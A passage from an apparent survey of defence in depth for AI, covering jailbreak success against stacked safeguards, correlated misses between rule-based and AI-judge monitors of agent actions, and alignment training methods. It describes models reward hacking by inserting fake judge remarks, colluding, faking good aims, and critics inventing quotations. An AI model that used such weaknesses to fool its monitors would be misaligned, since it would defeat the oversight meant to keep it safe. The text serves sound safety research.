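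Multiplying the attack's success rates against each of the six safeguards gives an estimate of about 14% for getting past all six. Counting the behaviours on which every safeguard failed when attacked separately gives an estimate of 47%. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against all six together. The strongest safeguard let through 65% on its own, so the other five helped, but far less than expected from either estimate.

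Random variation between attack runs could explain much of the gap between 47% and 57%, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours. Requiring success in two runs lowers the figure by seven points even without safeguards, which is about the size of the gap they found for pairs of safeguards. Requiring it in six runs would lower the figure further. Whatever the cause of the gap, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look safer than it was.

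The safeguards clearly did interact on harmless requests. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 such requests between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Usually a stack refuses a harmless request only if at least one of its layers would refuse it alone, but two of these safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, and in combination they caused new refusals. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set, chosen to test for overcautious refusals.

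A second attack, which worked differently, changed the ranking of the safeguards. It had about a thirtieth of the first attack's budget, so it succeeded only 22% of the time even without protection. The guard model barely helped, letting through 19%, compared with 3% for the first attack. The reminder to refuse, which had been useless against the first attack, let through only 7%, though a bigger budget might have raised that figure.

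Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any measurement of how well safeguards complement each other applies only to the combination of safeguards, attacker and model tested. An estimate from a weak attacker should be treated as an upper limit on how much the safeguards' failures differ.

The experiment also covers only single messages, one set of behaviours and two old, small models, so the numbers may not carry over to today's commercial products. The test with identical prompts ran only once for each model. An automated grader judged most of the answers, and it gave a different result about 5% of the time when it judged the same answer twice. One of the two researchers checked 618 difficult or sampled answers and found more successful attacks than the grader had, though this didn't change the main result.

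On Llama-2, the correlation between runs with no safeguard varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to serve as a baseline for any pair of safeguards. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours on that model. The method works better on weak safeguards than on the strong ones developers most need to know about. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not solve this problem.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

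If an attacker can beat every weak layer, a developer might do better to spend the whole budget on one strong layer. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD, 2025) argues that an intelligent attacker can get past any number of defences below a certain strength with little extra effort. For instance, consumer antivirus software and firewalls would not stop a government's hackers, however many were installed. More layers also make a system harder to understand and give attackers more interactions to exploit. For a superintelligent AI, Delaney would much prefer one strong safety argument whose steps are easy to check over several fuzzy ones.

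Readers replied that this isn't what defence in depth means. Chris Leong compared it to lining up six children in front of a tank. The commenter zeshen, drawing on safety engineering, said engineers add barriers because even a very good one sometimes fails, and that this never justified making any of them weak. OscarD answered that money is limited, so somebody has to choose between a few stronger layers and many weaker ones.

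Whether to build several weak layers or one strong one depends on how much time attackers have. Suppose the same money buys either five layers that each take an attacker 10 hours to beat or one that takes 1,000. Someone with 100 hours gets past all five weak layers in 50, but probably gives up on the strong one. This matches what Gashi and colleagues found for keys, where a second key adds little once an attacker can complete a full search.

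The strong layer is the better choice only if it is as strong as the developer believes. Delaney accepts that even an argument for a very low risk may contain an unnoticed flaw. If there is a 5% chance that the 1,000-hour layer has a flaw that lets attackers through, a second layer that stops half of those attacks cuts the risk from 5% to 2.5%. Raising the first layer to 2,000 hours would not fix the flaw.

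Alotaibi and Ahmed's results partly support each side. Against the first attack, adding six safeguards to the guard model made no measurable difference to security and raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%, roughly as Delaney would predict. But a developer who had kept only the guard model would have been badly exposed to the second attack. The simple reminder did better against that attack, though it would have been easy to discard after the first test. A developer should probably start with one strong layer, then choose the next by how well it stops the attacks that beat the first, even if its average miss rate is unimpressive.

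## Whether automated checks miss the same cases: measurements on AI systems

Two automated checks can miss the same harmful cases even when nobody is trying to get past them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment could show little about this because most of their safeguards stopped almost nothing. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five checks that each stop most dangerous actions, at least those of familiar kinds.

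### Five checks on the same actions

An AI agent that uses a company's tools can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so developers often check each action before it runs. Yang used 1,119 proposed actions written as test cases, with 560 labelled as actions to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

One of the checks is a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The other four are judges, language models that read the proposed action and give a verdict. Three of the judges are Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and the fourth is GPT-5.5. Each check answers "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and "review" sends the action to a person. In the table, a check misses a dangerous action if it answers "allow" or "warn".

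| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Opus misses about 10% of dangerous actions overall, but about half of those that Haiku misses. Of the dangerous actions that get past the rules, Opus misses only 9%, so multiplying the miss rates of Opus and the rules gives nearly the correct share that both miss.

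All six pairs of judges have clearly correlated misses, with φ between 0.15 and 0.60. For the four pairs that combine the rules with a judge, φ is within about 0.04 of zero.

This is likely because rules and judges work so differently. A rule matches particular strings, so it misses a dangerous command that isn't on its list, even if the danger would be obvious to a reader. A judge evaluates the meaning of an action and can be wrong about one that looks routine, even if it contains a string that a rule would catch.

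It is less clear why the judges miss so many of the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of uneven difficulty. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on how difficulty is measured and misses are counted. Disguised commands don't seem to be the cause. Two judges were less likely to both miss an action if it contained one, although there were few such cases.

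### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts these overlaps into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through as many dangerous actions as the real stack does. The typical miss rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The formula is:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

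Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so g is 0.105. Their joint miss rate is 0.052, which gives −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32. Together they protect about as well as one and a third independent judges. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the result is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means the pair misses the same actions a little less often than two independent checks would.

The measure reaches its lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, when the layers' misses overlap as much as their miss rates allow. The floor is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. If the rules missed every action that Opus misses, their joint miss rate would be 10.5% and the measure would be 1.06. The floor can be much higher when one layer is far weaker than the other. A layer that misses 50% of cases and one that misses 5% count as at least 1.6 layers, even if the weaker one catches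 nothing that gets past the stronger. A reader who saw only the 1.6 might think the weaker layer added protection.

If a "review" verdict also counts as a miss, any two of the four judges are worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules combined with one judge are worth about 1.9 to 2.1 layers, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together are worth 1.65 layers, less than the rules combined with any one judge.

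Using a second judge from a different company didn't help much. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions. Together, it and GPT-5.5 were worth 1.26 layers, about the same as two Claude models.

The measure shows how much the checks' misses overlap, not how safe the system is. Two independent checks that each miss half of all dangerous actions get a perfect score of 2 but together let through 25% of those actions, five times as many as two checks that both miss the same 5% and score only 1.

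### Why a more accurate check may add nothing

A check's miss rate when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang added different checks to a stack of three judges and counted the dangerous actions each one caught that the stack had missed. The table adds up the counts for all four ways of choosing three judges out of four, so the same action can count more than once. "Review" counts as a miss.

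| Added check | Misses alone | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Fixed rules with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The fixed rules and the average judge miss nearly the same share of dangerous actions, but when added to a stack of judges, the rules catch almost four times as many additional actions as the average judge does. The extra cloud rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but every three-judge stack already caught those actions. A developer who chose checks by miss rate would therefore have added cloud rules that gave these stacks no extra protection.

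The extra rules also made the rule set look less independent of the judges. They removed only misses that the judges didn't share, so the judges shared a larger proportion of the rules' remaining misses. Littlewood's warning about the beta factor applies here too, because improving one layer makes earlier measurements of overlap out of date.

The rules had an advantage on two of the three sets of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added new rules when the other exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets, but 53% in the third, which covered less familiar areas such as cloud accounts and software supply chains.

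The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions, so even if their misses had been independent of the judges', they would have let through about half of the dangerous actions the judges missed. A developer choosing a second layer therefore needs one that works differently from the first and also covers the area where the agent will operate.

### When a check hands the decision to a person

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the rules or the other judges did. If sending an action to a person counts as catching it, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of the dangerous actions and is easily the most accurate judge. Otherwise it misses 9.8%, which is typical of the judges.

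Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by this choice, though some only became stronger or weaker. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but it had sent eight of them to a person for review. Its misses also seemed less correlated with the other judges' misses until "review" counted as a miss, which removed about half of the apparent benefit of using a judge from another company.

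The right way to count depends on what happens after the judge answers. If people stop a share h of the dangerous actions sent to them, GPT-5.5 and its reviewers together miss:

1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − h)

With reviewers who stop 80% of these actions, the total is about 3.1%. If the agent carries on while the request awaits review, h is zero. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which figure a real company should expect.

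### How far the result goes

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but didn't establish that they are independent. Only seven actions got past both the rules and Opus, so the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice what independence predicts.

Before collecting the final verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set a test for independence based on the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. To pass, a pair's whole range of plausible ratios had to lie between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after Yang corrected for testing four pairs, and for the rules and GPT-5.5 the range was 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test based on φ, but Yang rejected that test as useless because two judges with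 an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed it.

The rules also did less well on a collection of risky commands from another research team, missing 77% of them. The judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale from 0 (the greatest possible overlap in misses) to 1 (independence), pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19 and pairs that included the rules scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with at least 0.86 for pairs that included the rules in the main data. Combining rules with a judge was still better than using two judges, but multiplying their miss rates would have given a badly wrong estimate of how often both miss a command.

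A monitor can also change without its owner noticing. Yang requested a particular version of Opus, but the provider used an older one for 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the switch was visible only in the log of which model handled each call. Error rates can differ greatly between versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. The overlap between judges stayed much the same across versions, so it may be more stable than any one judge's miss rate.

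This study is the most directly useful one here for a company that checks its agents' actions, because its checks and cases resemble those in real use. The company can learn little from it about attackers, because someone who has read the rules can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

### Why language models err alike

Judges from different companies may miss the same cases because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random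 guessing.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

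Shared mistakes affect any system in which one model checks another. If the judging model has no answer key and relies on what it would have answered, it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

The 60% figure can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, and doesn't show how often that happens.

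Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

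It also accounts for the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they choose different options.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

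They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This could cancel some of the benefit of better monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and φ is 0.3, so 3.7% of harmful cases get past both. If a new generation halves each miss rate but raises φ to 0.5, 2.6% get past both, compared with 1.7% if φ had stayed at 0.3.

Exam questions can't show whether monitors miss the same harmful requests. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that, for some strongly correlated pairs of models, errors were more closely linked in bad cases than in good ones. A developer who measured the correlation on ordinary traffic, or averaged it over all cases, could therefore underestimate it for harmful requests.

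Developers may be able to predict which models will fail together before they have any labelled test cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file-compression software to compare how 38 models write. If two responses share phrases and structure, the software saves more space by compressing them together. They shuffled the text to estimate how much of this saving came only from the length of the responses and the characters in them, and removed that part.

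Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing differed more were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of exam questions. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning. Groups of five models chosen for their differences in writing gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method could help a developer draw up a shortlist of monitors, but it doesn't estimate how often they will fail together. Tieman and Markou left testing it on agents to future work.

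### What a vote can recover

Some developers combine several judges by majority vote, hoping the judges' individual mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

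Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Effective votes describe how much averaging reduces random error, while Yang's equivalent layers describe how often every check misses at once.

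The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge was more accurate than the majority (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently, they would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

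Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because people often disagreed about the answer. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The test can't show whether the nine models' errors would overlap as much when looking for dangerous actions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of the models answered 84.3% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

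The vote failed partly because the models shared mistakes, not only because weaker models outnumbered the best one. The average model was right about 75% of the time, and if 15 such models made independent errors, a majority of them would be right on about 98% of questions. At least one model in the panel nearly always gave the correct answer, but that answer was outvoted when most of the models made the same mistake.

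Monitors can be set up so that any one of them can block an action, instead of deciding by vote. One correct monitor is then enough, so the relevant figure is the 98.4%, not the 84.3%. But this setup raises more false alarms than a vote would.

The remaining 1.6% comes from only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and one of them asked about an official document that Manrique and colleagues hadn't given to the models. They also found an error in another of the hardest questions. When joint failures are this rare, a few bad test cases can account for much of the measured rate, so the 1.6% doesn't show that some legal questions are beyond every model.

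Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much error remains even in the largest possible panel. Their model gives each language model a hidden score on every true-or-false question. Part of the score is common to all the models and reflects how hard the question is, and the rest is random. A language model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold. If each is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between their hidden scores, then even the best way of combining infinitely many answers leaves an error rate of:

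Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the panel is still wrong about 3.5% of the time. Turkmen and colleagues also proved that choosing the most accurate models is best when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model that fails on different questions can be a better addition.

### Why pairs don't settle the whole panel

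The correlation between each pair of layers doesn't determine how often all three fail together. An earlier example showed this for layers that are uncorrelated in pairs, and it is also true of monitors whose misses are correlated. In both columns of the next table, each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 harmful cases and each pair has 30 misses in common, so every pair has a φ of 0.22.

| Harmful cases missed by | Pattern A | Pattern B |
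|---|---|---|
| All three monitors | 30 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 90 |
| Exactly one | 210 | 120 |
| None | 760 | 790 |

If any single monitor can block a case, 3% of harmful cases get through in pattern A and none in pattern B, because in pattern A any case that gets past two monitors also gets past the third. Pairwise data can't be used to distinguish the two patterns, since each pair of monitors misses the same share of cases together in both.

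Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that this holds for any panel of three or more and measured how much it matters in practice. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

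Chen explains the difference by supposing that a share π of problems defeats every model, while on the others each model errs independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then:

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

This has the same form as the earlier bound for a common cause, so adding models can't bring it below π. For two models, the pairwise statistics describe the joint failures exactly. With all 67 models, the simplest prediction from the average correlation was too low by a factor of about 2.5. An earlier version of the analysis got a factor of 32 because it used φ in a formula that needed the correlation between hidden scores.

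The share of questions that every model got wrong also depended heavily on the question format. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, almost none defeated every model when they were multiple-choice, but 10 (12.7%) did when the models had to write their own answers. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice results can therefore make a panel of models look safer than it would be in open-ended work, such as looking for flaws in a long piece of code.

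None of Chen's models were acting as safety monitors, so the 5.2% figure can't be used to estimate how often a set of monitors would all miss an attack. But the proof applies equally to monitors and mathematics, so a developer has to directly count the attacks that all the monitors miss.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A company often doesn't know which cases in its real traffic are harmful, so it can't count the ones its monitors all miss. It could treat disagreement between monitors as a warning sign instead, but Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement can't reveal an error all the monitors share. If every monitor rates a response two points too high, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error. Only outside evidence about the response's real quality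 can expose it.

Probes that read a model's internal activity also make correlated errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on whether factual claims were true, comparing the models' written answers with the results of such probes. Two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time by their written answers and 9.1% of the time by the probes. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (φ = 0.28 compared with 0.25).

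Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but had little effect on how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A small drop in correlation can't lower that rate much if the individual error rates stay high, and it doesn't lower it at all if the more different model is also less accurate.

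Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error.

Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The test finds those six errors and misses the other four. In the measurements, the test found between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method of reading them.

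A developer could try something similar with monitors by asking whether a command deletes customer data and, separately, whether it leaves all customer data intact. If two monitors each return "yes" to both questions, they share a weakness that the developer can investigate. The test does not detect the error if both monitors consistently classify a destructive command as harmless.

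## Failure conditions shared by alignment training methods

Developers can run two monitors on the same actions and count the ones that both miss. They can't test methods of training a very capable model to be safe this way, because the worst failures, such as a model that behaves well only until its release, may not show up beforehand. Dung and Mai therefore compared seven training methods by reasoning about which of seven conditions would give each method a "non-negligible chance" of failing. They released the analysis in October 2025 and published a conference version in July 2026.

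### Seven methods and seven conditions

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models: human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judges with a model that applies a set of written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor despite the supervisor's mistakes.

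In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains those AIs to match the combined result, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

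The table lists the conditions and the methods that Dung and Mai think each one threatens.

| Condition | Methods it threatens |
|---|---|
| Cost: developers won't or can't accept the expense or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (unclear for debate) |
| Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (unclear for Scientist AI) |
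| Early deception: the model learns early in training to fake good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (unclear for Scientist AI) |
| Emergent misalignment: training on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
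| Hard evaluation: judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Dangerous generalisation: good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Every failure condition except cost threatens both AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. The same conditions threaten human feedback, except for collusion, which cannot occur because no second AI takes part. Adding either of the other methods to human feedback therefore covers none of its five failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three methods alone carries high risk.

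Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only dangerous generalisation threatens both. Debate might reveal a deceptive model, since its opponent gains by exposing it. Representation engineering might still work despite collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation and rapid progress. Dung and Mai recommend much more research on adding debate to ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further layer.

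They also recommend research on generalisation, because problems with it threaten all but one of the methods. They think private companies are unlikely to fund Scientist AI or iterated amplification, so they suggest that publicly funded projects pursue these methods, preferably Scientist AI. More generally, they would often prioritise research on a method that fails under different conditions from the others over research on a more reliable one that shares their failure conditions.

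Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and don't claim that either list is complete. They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training. Their results therefore don't show that all of a company's safeguards would fail together, although training can weaken monitoring.

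### Where the table and the text disagree

Some of Dung and Mai's explanations contradict their own table. The conference version of Dung and Mai has the same contradictions.

| Method and condition | In the table | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification: early deception and collusion | Not threatened | AIs working on subtasks may deceive or collude |
| Scientist AI: capability | Unclear | Threatened |
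| Representation engineering: generalisation | Threatened | Threatened in one passage, not in another |
| Representation engineering: cost | Not threatened | Low cost in one passage, moderate in another |

These differences affect the recommendations. Dung and Mai favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification because these methods have the fewest failure conditions. In the table, Scientist AI has one and iterated amplification has two, but representation engineering also has two and is far cheaper. If the text is correct instead, Scientist AI has two and iterated amplification has four, which makes the case for iterated amplification much weaker.

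The table is probably right about representation engineering and generalisation. Of the two passages, only the one that matches the table includes a reason, which is that training a model against internal signs of deception may teach it to deceive more effectively. If the table is right, debate and representation engineering still share one serious failure condition.

None of this changes the finding about human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, where the table and the text agree.

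### What a shared condition leaves open

Two methods that share a failure condition may still fail at different times. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early deception, and each method fails 30% of the time when it occurs. If the methods fail independently once deception is present, both fail together 1.8% of the time overall. If they always fail together, the figure is 6%. Dung and Mai's table would be the same in either case, so it can't replace a measured correlation.

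The same condition can also affect one method much sooner than another. Dung and Mai think rapid progress threatens AI feedback because they knew of no demonstration that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model. With debate, they worry that people might be no better at judging a superintelligent debate than gorillas would be at judging a human one. That gap is far larger, so debate might keep working long after AI feedback had failed.

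The number of conditions also doesn't show how likely they are. In the table, cost is the only condition that definitely threatens Scientist AI, but Dung and Mai expect private companies to face it. A method offers little protection if almost nobody adopts it, however few other weaknesses it has. Adding a cheap second method doesn't fix this, because a developer who skips the expensive one is left with only the cheap method and all its failure conditions.

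Two methods can also fail together without sharing a failure condition. Suppose debate fails whenever AI systems collude, representation engineering fails whenever a model learns early deception, and each condition has a 10% chance of arising. If the conditions are independent, both methods fail 1% of the time. But a deceptive model is probably more likely to collude. If half the cases of early deception also involve collusion, both methods fail 5% of the time.

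In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training by attackers, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a form of representation engineering that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, but attackers can usually train such protections away within a few hundred steps.

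The two defences therefore compensated for each other's weaknesses as long as an attacker used only one technique. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the missing information. Results for each attack on its own would have made the combined defences look safe.

When only one method fails, the other has to keep the model safe by itself. If early deception defeats representation engineering, for example, debate has to catch the deceptive model without its help. A method marked "not threatened" may still be unable to do this, because the entry means only that the condition poses no special danger to it.

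The developer must also be able to use representation engineering and debate on the same model. Representation engineering works on a model that already has its abilities. Dung and Mai assume that in debate a model learns its abilities and good behaviour together, whereas today's models learn most of their abilities before safety training begins. Dung and Mai therefore leave open whether debate can be added to ordinary training.

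### Debate on a real model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since added debate to AI-feedback training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. With AI feedback alone, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. Debate added a critic that argued the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost.

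With AI feedback alone, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake remarks from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

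Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate and AI feedback share five failure conditions in Dung and Mai's table, yet the critic prevented a failure that occurred when AI feedback was used alone. This is good evidence that methods with many shared failure conditions can still help each other. It also shows that debate can be added late in a capable model's training, at least for mathematics.

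The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them.

The experiment provides little evidence about early deception, the one condition in which debate is supposed to compensate for representation engineering. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction. In one version with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge. The judge made more mistakes, but the solver's accuracy still peaked at about the same level. They call this a mild test, and a model with its own reasons to deceive would probably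 be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Dung and Mai's confidence that debate can expose deception is based on mathematical proofs that honest strategies succeed under ideal conditions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in a related game, but the agents didn't reliably learn the behaviour the theory predicts, and some exploited the weaknesses of the agent assessing their claims. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved that a few wrong decisions by the judge can lead to large errors in what a model learns. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in tests on small models that weak judges and long debates can make deliberate underperformance slower to train away.

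Debate may still turn out to work against deceptive models, but for now its entry in the table is a hope based on theory.

### Combining repairs for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is easier to study because researchers can produce it on purpose and then try to remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three repairs: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training, such as telling the model that it is malicious, so that the bad behaviour looks like obedience instead of the model's normal character.

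All three repairs worked well on standard tests but could fail when a prompt resembled the training data. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about 22% of its answers were misaligned when it was prompted to answer in a coding format. After inoculation, even a harmless instruction to be truthful could bring the bad behaviour back in GPT-4.1.

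The repairs share a failure condition but differ in how often they fail under it. When developers further trained a model on 10,000 harmless examples after training it on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers with the coding format only about 0.4% of the time. A yes-or-no table would show this repair and the mixed training data as equally vulnerable, although the mixed data failed more than 50 times as often.

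*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined two repairs on GPT-4.1, inoculation prompting and mixing in the model's own descriptions of itself from before the harmful training. The two repairs mostly reduced different kinds of misbehaviour, and together they worked better than either alone. The combination also reduced misalignment when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, which is where inoculation tends to fail.

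This is the most direct evidence here that two training methods can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but it comes from one model and one set of harmful training data. Tagade and colleagues compared average scores on four tests and didn't count the cases where both repairs failed.

The order of training can matter as much as the choice of methods. Tagade and colleagues trained a Qwen model to give risky financial advice, then trained it on correct financial or medical advice, which nearly restored its normal behaviour. When they trained it on the correct advice first, the harmful training left it more misaligned than the harmful training alone did.

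Other methods may be easier to combine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data improved its alignment and complemented later safety training, with little loss of general ability. Methods used this early could help if deception starts before representation engineering can be applied. But two methods can each improve a model's average behaviour and still fail in the same situations, so a developer would have to test the combined model in the situations where each method fails alone.

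## Combining confidence in the parts of a safety case

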